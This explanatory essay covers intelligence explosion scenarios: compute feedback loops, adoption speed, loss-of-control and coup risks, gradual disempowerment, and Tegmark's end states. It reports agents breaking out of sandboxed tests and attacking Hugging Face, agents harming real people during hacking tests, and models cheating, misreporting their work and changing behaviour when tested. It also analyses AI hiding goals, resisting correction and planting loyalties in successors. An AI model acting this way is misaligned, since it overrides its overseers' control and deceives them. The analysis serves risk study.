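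This calculation assumes full automation from the start, no shortage of compute or data, and an *r* that stays near 1.4. In two of the three fields, the 90% range for *r* extends below 1, where progress would not accelerate. The value of λ is also surprisingly high, since duplicated work usually keeps it below 1. With the same *r* but a λ of 0.6, progress would take about three years to become ten times as fast, and reaching that speed would require software to become a million times as efficient, rather than about 400 times.

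However, starting from the recent pace leaves out any jump from adding millions of researchers, which accounts for most of the speed in Davidson and Houlden's estimate. The other estimate relies on compounding instead, so the two support each other less than their results suggest.

The time each pass through the feedback loop takes could limit both how fast an explosion runs and how soon it reaches the wider world. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord considers it very unlikely that AI could keep shortening this time indefinitely, because some steps, such as training, need a minimum amount of time. He thinks it plausible that progress would speed up while AI was shortening the loop, then continue at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off. In that case, progress might never exceed a tenfold speedup.

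### Software, chips and factories

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops that could drive an explosion. In the software loop, AI writes better AI software. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of semiconductor companies, and the better chips then run more and better AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories, and even mine the raw materials. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate the loops in that order.

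| Loop | Main delay | Possible growth in effective compute | Chance that progress accelerates, counting this loop and those above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a model | 10 trillion times | about 50% |
| Chip technology | many months to bring new technology into factories and make enough chips | a further million times | about 75% |
| Chip production | years to build factories | a further 100,000 times, or far more with solar power from space | about 90% |

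The delays grow because each loop involves more physical production than the last. A company can put a better algorithm into its next training run. Factories can start making a new chip design within weeks, but they would need about a year to make as many chips as already exist. Producing far more chips than that requires new factories.

The later loops, in chip technology and chip production, take an explosion further because their gains multiply with those from software. Better chips also make room for new software designed to suit them. Davidson and colleagues count a thousandfold increase in effective compute as one jump the size of that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Software could supply about four such jumps, chip technology two more, and chip production another two, or about five if solar power from space is available. These estimates assume that increases in effective compute will keep improving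 capability as much as they have in recent years, and nobody has tested that assumption over anywhere near so large an increase.

The hardware loops are also more likely to sustain an acceleration. Past research on computer hardware had an *r* of about 5. In production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so growth would accelerate if robots also improved their own design even slightly, as long as raw materials did not become too scarce. These likelihoods don't account for regulation or war. Even if the software loop were too weak to sustain itself, an explosion could still come later through chips and factories, and it would be much easier to notice.

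### Narrow and broad capability

Fast progress at an AI company does not guarantee equally fast progress in everything AI might do. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as finding improvements that score well on AI research benchmarks, from broad ones, which make AI useful across the economy. The feedback loop requires only that more efficient algorithms make AI much better at finding the next improvement. If broad capabilities depend less on efficient algorithms, AI could keep getting better at optimising AI while its usefulness to a hospital or a building firm improved slowly.

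Patel, by contrast, expects automated research to produce AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. This could happen if better research methods also let models learn from slow or unclear feedback. Ord warns that, even with unlimited effective compute, models may stop improving where no computer can check their answers.

If AI remained much better at narrow tasks than at broad ones, AI research could eventually slow too, making the acceleration temporary. But if skill at optimisation were enough to keep AI improving itself, the outside world might see little of the acceleration until AI became good at something else.

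### The technology and industrial explosions

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that advanced AI would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, which they call a technology explosion. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, because each year models become ten times cheaper to run at a given level of ability and companies have 2.5 times as much computing power to run them on. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI's share is small, but once AI's contribution matches that of humans, the total would start to grow at close to the AI rate.

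This argument could hold even if ideas become harder to find. In the United States, research effort grew by 5.15% a year between 1948 and 2014, a rate that would multiply it about 150-fold over a century. To fit a century of progress at that rate into a decade, effort would have to rise about 1,500-fold, or perhaps 7,000-fold if many researchers duplicated each other's work. Growing 25-fold a year, AI research effort would reach either level within three years of matching human research effort.

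The weaker assumption is that research effort is mostly thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be uneven. Mathematics and computational biology could speed up greatly, while particle physics and drug development would still wait for slow or expensive experiments. Chan and colleagues go further and argue that even AI that surpasses people at everything may not make technology advance much faster, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time.

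An industrial explosion would follow if AI and robots could also do most physical work. The number of workers now limits how fast an economy can grow, however much it invests. If robots could build more robots, along with the factories and power stations they need, the workforce would grow with the economy. This is the chip production loop applied to all of industry. The speed of the explosion would depend on how long a set of robots and factories took to build a copy of itself, so even very fast software improvement could not produce it overnight.

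People would not think any faster during an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. At that pace, the Manhattan Project would have produced the Hiroshima bomb in three months, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

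### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They distinguish between developing AI methods, turning those methods into products, and getting the products widely adopted. New methods can appear quickly, but products have to become reliable enough for real work. Companies then have to change their habits, jobs and rules to suit the products, which they can do only as fast as people and institutions adapt.

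Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Nearly forty years after the first central power station, it had done little for factory productivity. Owners had replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old layout, and the large gains came only when they reorganised factories around production lines. In medicine and other work where mistakes can do serious harm, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be even slower, and think it should be. They also warn that counting users exaggerates how far AI has spread. In a 2024 survey, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours.

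Much of this argument does not apply inside AI companies, where an intelligence explosion would start. These companies build their own tools, understand them well and compete to use them first. At Anthropic, for example, Claude came to write most of the merged code in little over a year. Slow adoption elsewhere would therefore have little direct effect on the software loop, but it could slow the loop indirectly by reducing the customer revenue that pays for chips.

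Another reply is that AI may do some of the reorganising itself. AI that could do an office worker's whole job might also learn the company's procedures and connect its old software, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. New companies could start with AI instead of changing old habits. This would weaken the comparison with electricity for digital work, but less so for construction or clinical trials, and laws would still take time to change.

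AI can also affect people who have not bought or adopted it. Chan and colleagues recount that in 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be doing isolated cybersecurity tests got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

AI has so far spread unevenly, as both sides would predict. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, describes software development and cybersecurity as already transformed but the wider course of AI as highly uncertain. Those two fields are digital, and people can often check the results quickly. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work inside OpenAI and Google favours Narayanan and Kapoor, who would expect a wide gap between what a model can sometimes do and what it does reliably. Their case is strong for hospitals and building sites but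 much weaker for work done on a computer. A few years of evidence can't settle whether AI will take decades to spread, especially if the technology keeps changing.

### *AI 2027* as a dated scenario

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, gives dates for a fast takeoff. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain has an AI better than any human programmer by March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher by August, and an AI far beyond the best human researchers by November. Davidson and Houlden calculate that this pace equals roughly six years of AI progress in eight months, and about ten years in thirteen months if it continues until AI is superintelligent in every field. Their own model gives only about a 20% chance of a faster pace.

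The story splits into two endings in autumn 2027, when OpenBrain finds evidence that its newest model is working against it. In one ending, the company keeps racing against China, the model builds a successor to serve its own goals, and AI later kills nearly everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows down, goes back to models whose reasoning people can read, and builds a superintelligence that obeys a small committee.

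The scenario's early predictions were too fast. When the AI Futures Project graded them in early 2026, it found that measurable progress during 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, although most of the descriptions of events were more accurate. By late 2026, actual progress was much closer to the scenario, in which AI doubles OpenBrain's pace of algorithmic progress by the end of 2026 and triples it in January 2027. METR found that the overall pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, which would mean a two- to threefold speedup in algorithmic progress, or less if extra chips explain part of it. Lifland and colleagues now project a superhuman AI researcher at the end of 2027, only a few months later than in the scenario.

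The scenario has a good record on the run-up to an explosion, but that record doesn't test its account of the explosion, which doesn't begin until 2027. In the scenario, one company is three to nine months ahead of all the others, whereas in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had almost equal scores on Epoch's index.

### One leading project or many

A short lead matters more when progress is faster, so an explosion could turn "modest AI capability leads into decisive ones", as Chan and colleagues put it. They cite an estimate that the best openly available models are about four months behind the leading closed ones. Suppose one project is that far behind another. At the recent pace, the leader is ahead by four months of progress. If the leader's research becomes ten times as fast, then by the time its rival reaches the same speed, the leader will be ahead by what would have been more than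 three years of progress at the recent pace.

The rival still reaches the same point four months later, so the lead is decisive only if the leader can do something lasting in the meantime. That depends on how quickly AI can change the wider world. A much better AI might take over computer networks within weeks, but it could not build a fleet of warships in that time. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how slowly institutions change, a leader might be far ahead in the laboratory and find little use for the advantage before others caught up. Even so, rivals who feared such a lead might attack before they fell too far behind.

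The type of explosion also affects how many people share the power it brings. According to Davidson and colleagues, a software explosion would probably happen first in the United States and favour whoever owned the AI chips and algorithms. An explosion that also needed better chips would give some of the power to companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands that control parts of chip manufacturing. The slowest kind, which would need new factories, would require the cooperation of the most people and favour countries that can build quickly, such as China and the Gulf states.

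Whether one project pulls ahead also depends on how easily others can copy it, as Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in 2008. So far ideas have spread quickly, because companies sell access to their best models, publish some of their research and hire each other's staff. A company whose AI did most of its research would have less reason to do any of this. It could keep its strongest models for its own use, and fewer researchers would know its newest methods, leaving rivals fewer to hire. Scores for released models would then be a poor guide to who was ahead.

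## How the outcome could be bad

If one company or government pulled far ahead in AI, it might misuse its lead or lose control of its AI. Even without a clear leader, people could gradually lose influence to AI, or rapid progress could lead to war. Slower progress would bring these dangers too, but an intelligence explosion would leave less time to notice and correct mistakes.

### Loss of control to AI

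An AI system can be very good at pursuing a bad goal. A chess program searches for moves that win, and a programmer could change a few characters to make it search equally well for moves that lose. Philosophers use the term "orthogonality thesis" for the general claim that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. A superintelligence might therefore understand perfectly what people want and still pursue something else.

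Power is also useful for many different goals. Whether an AI is trying to cure a disease or get a high score on a test, more computing power will help, and it will fail if somebody switches it off first. An AI with a goal that nobody intended may therefore have reason to hide that goal, resist correction and gather resources.

These two claims show only that a dangerous AI is possible. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that it is the likely result in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which they co-wrote, makes a similar case. They argue that AI will not stop at the human level. In Go, for example, it went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best within a year. They also argue that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones. Developers reward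 behaviour rather than writing goals into a model's code, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's.

The step from imperfect goals to deadly ones is the most doubtful. Models learn from human writing, so their goals are not a random draw from all possible goals. Power is also much less useful to an AI whose only goal is to finish today's task than to one with plans for the next century. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* argues that alignment requires only "robust reasonable compliance" rather than love of humanity, and that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. That might happen if trustworthy AI systems ran on most of the world's chips and contained the unaligned one.

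A reader of *The Problem* objected that its argument depends on a very fast takeoff. If AI improved slowly, developers could find bad goals in weak systems and learn to correct them. But Forethought points out that a capable AI with bad goals might behave well until it could take power. Success with weaker systems would then be poor evidence about stronger ones.

### Christiano's warning

In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (September 2026), Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" that people would irreversibly lose control of AI in the very near term. Christiano once led alignment research at OpenAI and made the case for a gradual takeoff in 2018. He had long believed that AI would be made safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

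Christiano argues that because companies train agents to get as much reward as they can, an agent might come to want the reward itself, or something that usually goes with it, and then treat human oversight as an obstacle. He also thinks that six months of fully automated research could improve algorithms more than they have improved in the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

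By mid-November, Christiano's estimate was higher. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said that the coming year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and that the risk would be significantly worse than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. At that speed, he saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within the year. If nearly all the danger comes from superintelligence, these figures imply a more than 30% chance that it would escape control if developers built it at that speed.

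Christiano describes his September numbers as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. Other experts have given similar estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). TechSpot reports that Hubinger said the risk from current models is low and that the worry is superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable". The experts' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they know one another's arguments.

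Much of the criticism of Christiano's statement on LessWrong was about his decision to join OpenAI's board rather than his case for the risk. People who doubt that an explosion is coming pose a stronger challenge to that case. Erdil, for example, thinks it unlikely that an explosion will produce superhuman AI before 2029.

### Alignment across generations

In an intelligence explosion, AI would build its own successors, and the most powerful system might come many generations after the last one people built themselves. If each model passed on 99% of what people intended, about 82% (0.99²⁰) would be left after 20 generations. The figure would be 98% if each model passed on 99.9%, and 36% if each passed on 95%.

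Nobody can measure fidelity this precisely, and which traits a model loses may matter more than how much it loses. A model that lost only its willingness to accept correction could be far more dangerous than one that lost its politeness.

The calculation also assumes that every generation loses the same share. That share would grow if a flawed model were worse at aligning its successor, or if it deliberately passed on its own goals, which Chan and colleagues call poisoning the successor's development. If the loss began at 1% and doubled with each generation, 18% would be left after seven generations.

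Errors might instead stay small if people, or AI they trusted, compared every model with the original intention and not just with the previous model. A scribe who copies from the original manuscript does not carry over earlier scribes' mistakes. If each check recovered half of the accumulated loss, the total remaining after each check would stay below 1%. More capable AI might also be better at checking. But a flaw that one generation's tests miss will go uncorrected, and the next generation's tests may miss it for the same reason.

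Christiano told Patel that no single approach now in use has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI will find a solution during the explosion. Chan and colleagues agree that AI could speed up safety research, but they regard reliable oversight of AI by AI as unsolved. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* denies that an "AI scientist" will solve safety for us.

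### How current models behave

Current models do not reliably do what their developers intend. Chan and colleagues, drawing partly on system cards (developers' reports on new models), say that models sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, although their task did not call for it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents at different organisations. The institute paused its riskiest tests and tightened security before resuming most of its work.

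Oversight is also getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the same institute, reports that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than expected. Christiano said in a lecture that models can also notice when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour (reported in Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

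This is good evidence that training does not fully control behaviour, but much weaker evidence that models have lasting plans to take power. The institute had given its agents a hacking task, and an agent that goes too far in pursuing a task may have no aims beyond it.

An intelligence explosion would make such failures harder to handle. With slower progress, developers can study one model's faults before they train the next. At ten times the recent pace, AI would advance as much during a two-month safety test as it used to in 20 months. Chan and colleagues add that people who stopped doing the research would lose the expertise they needed to find problems.

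Switching off a superintelligence might not be simple. Christiano expects that an AI working against a government could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If the government tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether the AI, the government or a technology company was to blame.

### Seizure of power by a few people

An AI that does exactly what its owner wants removes the danger of an AI takeover but makes it easier for a person to seize power. People who seize power have always needed others to carry out their orders. In August 1991, the men who tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev commanded the Soviet army and the KGB, but their coup collapsed within days, after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament. Dictators still depend on officials and soldiers who could abandon them. If AI could do their work, a ruler would no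 longer need their consent.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could make a coup possible. In the first, the head of a government or company replaces staff with AI that is openly loyal to that leader rather than to the law or the institution. In the second, someone gives AI systems a secret loyalty, and other people use them in armies and ministries without knowing about it. In the third, a small group has sole access to AI that is much better than any other at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

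A model that was secretly loyal to one person could pass on that loyalty when it helped to train its successor, just as it might pass on bad goals. After several generations, that person might control systems that many other people had tested and approved.

The plan would still have to succeed outside the data centre. Armies adopt new technology slowly, and human soldiers can refuse orders. Rival companies, courts and other branches of government would have AI of their own. If that AI were only a few months behind, the plotters' advantage might not last long enough to use. These objections are strong as long as AI progress keeps its present pace and rivals stay close.

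An intelligence explosion would weaken that reply, because a few months' lead could amount to years of progress. It would also mean that fewer people had to know about the plan. A frontier company now employs thousands of people, any of whom might notice something wrong and report it. If AI did all the research, a few executives could direct it with hardly any witnesses. Forethought adds that if an industrial explosion followed, a frontier company could build an automated army very quickly, without having to win over an existing one.

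Developers could train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, no matter who gave the order. That would restore some of the protection that disobedient soldiers provide. But it would also mean giving up some human control, because the AI would have to decide which orders are illegitimate, and people may have trouble correcting it if it judges badly. Plotters who relied on AI to stay in power would have a similar problem, because they would lose that power if the AI turned out to have goals of its own.

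### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also need human work, which creates an incentive to keep people educated, healthy and reasonably content. The second reason is easy to overlook because these systems have always needed human work.

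In the United States, labour income is about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending is about 70%. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and so would people's spending unless governments redistributed income. Companies would then have less reason to make what people want. Firms that insisted on close human oversight would lose to firms that didn't, so the change could happen even if most managers disliked it.

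Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to states. A government that taxes its citizens needs them to be productive, and one that recruits its police and soldiers from among them can't mistreat them without limit. AI could supply both the revenue and the security forces. The closest existing case is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil and tends to be less responsive to its people. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft, apply and interpret the laws.

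Losses in one area could speed up losses in another. For example, companies that profited from replacing workers could spend the profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which would make it harder to protect the remaining jobs.

People might be comfortable at first. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people are richer than before but control a shrinking share of the economy. They compare this to the situation of Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which now produce more elaborate art and reach more people than ever but have little influence on the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and materials until many people can't afford necessities.

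*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that human workers will first have to compete with teams that combine people and AI assistants. If these teams win because they are more efficient, but their output reflects their human members' values less and less, important work could drift away from human values while people are still doing part of it.

Dependence on AI need not lead to permanent disempowerment. People depend on doctors and power companies without losing political influence to them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Voters could tax AI profits and distribute the revenue long before that point.

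Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would correct it, so societies slide towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička argues that people would notice, disagree about what was happening, organise and fight back, and that the outcome could branch or reverse. The history of technology gives this view some support, since people still decide whether to use what inventors make possible.

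Kulveit and colleagues offer a partial answer: the means of resistance depend on people being needed. A strike by workers whom AI can replace costs an employer little, and a state with automated surveillance and police could stop a protest before it grew. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, while the economy still depends on human labour. Institutions built in that period might outlast it. Norway, for example, was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one after decades of living partly on oil revenue.

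This route depends less on an intelligence explosion than any of the others. An explosion would mainly shorten the time between the first clear signs of trouble and the point at which strikes and protests stopped working. It could also make the change harder to ignore, because people may accept a slow loss of influence that they would resist if it happened in two years. Jedlička thinks the expectation of superintelligence could cause major social upheaval before any such system existed.

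### War and destructive technology

Nielsen (2025) thinks the debate about rogue AI distracts people from a more basic danger. Superintelligence would give its users enormous power and make dangerous technologies easier to create, even if it never disobeyed anyone. Many people find a rogue AI implausible and wrongly conclude there is no risk of extinction. In Nielsen's view, work on alignment could even speed up dangerous progress without making the world less vulnerable to the results.

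The destructive power of the world's explosives grew about ten-thousandfold between 1925 and the 1980s. Forethought expects a technology explosion to bring new kinds of weapons, such as engineered diseases and swarms of tiny armed drones. One drone for every person on Earth could fit inside a large aircraft hangar. An industrial explosion could also multiply existing arsenals, including nuclear ones.

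Faster research would help defenders as well as attackers, so the danger depends on which side gains more. Chan and colleagues think defenders could keep pace with attackers in cybersecurity, where both work at the speed of software. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

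Faster research can be dangerous if manufacturing and distribution don't speed up with it. Suppose experts see a new weapon coming five years ahead, and a defence takes three years, half for research and half for manufacturing and distribution. The defence is ready two years early. If all research becomes ten times as fast but manufacturing and distribution do not, the weapon arrives in six months and the defence in about 20, which leaves more than a year without protection.

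People could shorten that gap by building general defences in advance. Forethought suggests stockpiles of protective equipment, systems that detect new diseases early, and ultraviolet lighting that kills germs indoors. None of these requires knowing which disease is coming. Developers can also refuse to release a model with dangerous biological skills until they have working safeguards, though this helps only if every developer with such a model does the same.

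Rapid progress could also give countries a reason to start a war. Chan and colleagues write that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke conflict. If one state seemed about to gain a permanent advantage, its rival might prefer to fight while it still had a chance. Suppose the rival values continued independence at 1, defeat at 0 and a war now at 0.3. If *d* is the chance that waiting ends in defeat, then waiting is worth 1 − *d*, and an attack looks better once *d* is above 70%. The decision depends on the rival's own estimate of *d*, so it might attack even if the leader intends no harm.

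The leading state may feel the same pressure. Forethought gives the example of an effective missile defence, which would let a country launch a nuclear attack without fear of retaliation. If that country expected its rivals to build one too, it might be tempted to strike before it lost its advantage.

For a war to start this way, leaders would have to believe both that the other side's lead would be decisive and that an attack could prevent it. Both beliefs could easily be wrong. However good its rival's software is, a state with nuclear missiles on hidden submarines can retaliate until the rival builds something that can find the submarines or stop the missiles. Bombing data centres might delay the rival's AI by only a few years, at the risk of nuclear war. These good reasons not to attack are more persuasive when progress is slow enough for leaders to see that they still have time. In an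 intelligence explosion, leaders would have only weeks to judge a technology they had never seen, and waiting for better information could look dangerous.

A rival might also steal the AI instead of attacking it. Christiano told Patel that security at the leading companies is too weak to prevent this. A theft would remove one motive for war by narrowing the lead. But it would also give a second government a very powerful system, perhaps one that nobody could control. Neither side could then slow down without trusting the other to do the same.

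## The range of end states and what makes one good

Even if people avoid every catastrophe, an intelligence explosion could lead to very different worlds, and it isn't obvious which would be good. The best-known catalogue is in the physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), which describes twelve worlds that might exist within the next 10,000 years. Some include cyborgs, who are part human and part machine, and uploads, which are minds copied from brains into computers.

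The table follows Tegmark's descriptions, though the last two columns are partly a matter of judgment.

| Scenario | Does superintelligence exist? | Who is in control? | Do humans survive? | Are they free? | Are they likely to be content? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Yes, many | Property owners, mostly AIs | Yes, but perhaps not for good | In law, though some may be destitute | Some are |
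| Benevolent dictator | Yes | One AI | Yes | Only within its rules | Mostly |
| Egalitarian utopia | No | Humans, cyborgs and uploads | Yes | Largely | Yes |
| Gatekeeper | Yes | Humans, except over superintelligence | Yes | Yes, with that exception | Depends on the society they build |
| Protector god | Yes, in hiding | One AI | Yes | They feel free | Mostly |
| Enslaved god | Yes, in confinement | Whoever controls the AI | Yes | Depends on the controllers | Depends on the controllers |
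| Conquerors | Yes | AI | No | – | – |
| Descendants | Yes | AI | No, they gradually die out | Partly, until then | Yes, until then |
| Zookeeper | Yes | One AI | Some do | No | No |
| 1984 | No | A surveillance state | Yes | No | Many are, in ignorance |
| Reversion | No longer | Small farming communities | About 100 million do | Yes, but without modern technology | Unclear |
| Self-destruction | No | Nobody | No | – | – |

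People survive in nine of Tegmark's twelve scenarios, but they can change how the world works in few of them. Tegmark found that his friends and colleagues didn't agree on which scenario was best, and people who liked one usually disliked some part of it.

### What separates the dictator from the zookeeper

In both worlds, a single AI has complete power, but its goals differ. The benevolent dictator works out what makes human lives go well and provides it. It divides the Earth into sectors devoted to things like learning, art, religion or parties, and people can move between them. Some rules apply everywhere, including bans on harming others and on building a rival superintelligence. Anyone who breaks a sector's own rules can usually choose between the punishment and permanent exile from that sector.

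In Tegmark's zookeeper scenario, an AI keeps people for its own reasons, perhaps as curiosities. Tegmark points out that people design zoos to please the visitors rather than the animals, so life in a human zoo would probably be worse than it could be.

A small mistake could turn an AI meant to be a benevolent dictator into a zookeeper. Suppose developers build a friendly AI and tell it to keep at least a billion people safe and happy. If their definition of happiness is too crude, the AI might confine those people in a factory, feed them well and entertain them with drugs and virtual reality.

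Asking the inhabitants might not reveal the mistake, so their reported contentment is weak evidence that either world is good. People in the factory could honestly say they were happy. Under the dictator, people who want more freedom keep quiet because they know challenging the AI would be suicidal.

Both worlds could last a very long time, which is an advantage only if the AI had the right goal from the start. A dictator could correct some of its errors if it treated people's objections as evidence about what was good for them. If it were certain of its own theory of happiness, it would be much closer to a zookeeper, even if the sectors were pleasant.

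### Whether an "enslaved god" could last

In this scenario, people confine a superintelligence and use its inventions. This seems to offer the benefits of superintelligence while keeping humans in control, and Tegmark thinks some AI researchers aim for it by default.

The confinement would have to work for a very long time. If the AI had a one-in-a-thousand chance of escaping each year, the chance of holding it for a thousand years would be about 37%. Tegmark does the same kind of calculation for accidental nuclear war. The yearly risk might not stay constant, though, since people might get better at confinement and the AI might get better at escaping.

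Caution would also rule out much of what made the AI valuable, because the controllers could safely use only inventions that they understood and could build themselves.

If rival groups each had such an AI and went to war, the weaker one might loosen its controls to avoid defeat. A single group would avoid that danger but would need to govern itself well for centuries. Its leaders would need enough central power to act, but not so much that it invites abuse. They would also need to adapt their goals without letting them drift, since drifting goals can become terrible within a few generations. Tegmark says the Catholic Church is the only organisation to have lasted two thousand years, and critics accuse it of changing both too much and too little.

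### If the AI can suffer

Even a stable arrangement would be unjust if it depended on suffering. A being has moral standing if its interests matter for their own sake, and many philosophers think that anything able to suffer has moral standing. There is no agreed test for whether an AI can suffer.

Tegmark considers several ways to make confining an AI acceptable, such as building one that enjoys serving people or has no emotions. A critic could reply that enjoying servitude doesn't make it fair, just as it wouldn't for a person whose upbringing had removed the wish for anything else. The comparison is imperfect, since an AI may never have had other wishes to remove. It is also unclear whether a highly intelligent system with goals could lack anything like feelings about them.

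Tegmark's "zombie solution" is to build only AI that has no conscious experience. This would require knowing which features of a system produce consciousness. It would also make a takeover worse, because if an unconscious AI escaped and replaced humanity, there might be nobody left to experience anything. A third possibility is to let the AI enjoy a virtual world of its own in return for some work, but it would then have a reason to seize more computing power for that world.

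The number of minds could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that one company's chips could run about 20 million AI researchers. If there were a 1% chance that all of them could suffer, the expected number of beings able to suffer would be 200,000. Counting minds is hard, though, because many copies of one model may not be many separate minds.

Giving property and votes to AI systems that feel nothing could also be a serious mistake, because people might hand over control of the world for no moral gain. In the libertarian utopia scenario, AIs have full property rights and soon own almost everything.

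The question also arises in the egalitarian utopia, where intelligent robots do nearly all the work and have no rights. If the robots can suffer, that world is egalitarian only for its humans, cyborgs and uploaded minds.

### What could keep an egalitarian utopia going

Tegmark takes this scenario from Marshall Brain's novel *Manna* (2003). Robots build whatever people ask for from free designs, using recycled materials and renewable energy. Nobody owns ideas or goods, and everyone receives enough income to live well. The income also limits how much any one person can take.

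This world has no superintelligence, though the novel doesn't explain why. Its people have little reason to build one, since they already have what they need, but a single group that wanted more could still do it. Their technology is also moving toward superintelligence. They connect their brains to a network, and some live almost entirely in virtual reality. If they became uploads, little would stop them from expanding their own intelligence.

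Competition from outside is another danger. Suppose the utopia's economy grows by 2% a year and a rival's by 5%. If they start out equal, the rival's economy will be 18 times as large after a century. That may not matter to people who have enough, unless the rival wants their land or can threaten them with better weapons. Tegmark gives the example of the First Opium War, in which Britain defeated China. The Chinese had invented gunpowder, but firearms had developed more slowly there than in Europe.

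So besides its own members' restraint, the utopia needs every serious rival to accept the same limit, or some power able to enforce it. Tegmark thinks that a broad ban on technology would require a global totalitarian state, which would destroy the freedom that makes this world attractive. A narrower ban on superintelligence might need less surveillance, especially if training it still required large data centres.

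### Whether a gatekeeper gives up too much

A gatekeeper is a superintelligence whose only goal is to prevent anyone from creating another one, while interfering as little as possible. It would enforce the ban without a human police state. It might start by spreading the idea that people should govern themselves. If researchers persisted, it could distract them, sabotage their work or even erase their memories of it.

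People would otherwise run their own affairs. The gatekeeper would not stop war, famine or even human extinction unless another superintelligence were involved. People might also never settle other star systems if that turned out to require superintelligence.

Whether this gives up too much depends partly on how much AI the gatekeeper allows. As *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) defines the scenario, robots of slightly less than human intelligence are common. Such robots could still do a great deal of work. The larger drawback is that the decision is permanent, so a later generation might know how to build a safe superintelligence but be unable to do so.

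Developers could let people remove the gatekeeper by a large majority vote, but it would then have to tell a free vote from a manipulated one. To build the gatekeeper, they would have to give a superintelligence a goal that survived repeated self-improvement. This might be easier than teaching an AI everything people value, because the goal is narrower. But if they could do it reliably, they would have solved much of the problem that made superintelligence too dangerous to build.

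### What the twelve scenarios leave out

Tegmark doesn't claim the list is complete. Most scenarios apply one arrangement to the whole world, but the real outcome could be a mixture. People might govern the Earth democratically while AI-run companies own most of the solar system. One country might resemble the *1984* scenario while its neighbour resembles the libertarian utopia. People could also keep some influence without being in charge, as in the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

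The libertarian utopia is the only scenario on Tegmark's list with many competing superintelligences, and they have already agreed to respect property. Tegmark doubts that such an agreement would last for millennia. The list includes no world in which many AI systems keep competing without one. In that world, nobody would choose the outcome, and systems that spent resources on people could be outcompeted by those that didn't. But a mistake in one system's goals would be less likely to determine everyone's future. The leading companies are almost level in late 2026, so a future that at least starts with several powerful systems seems plausible.

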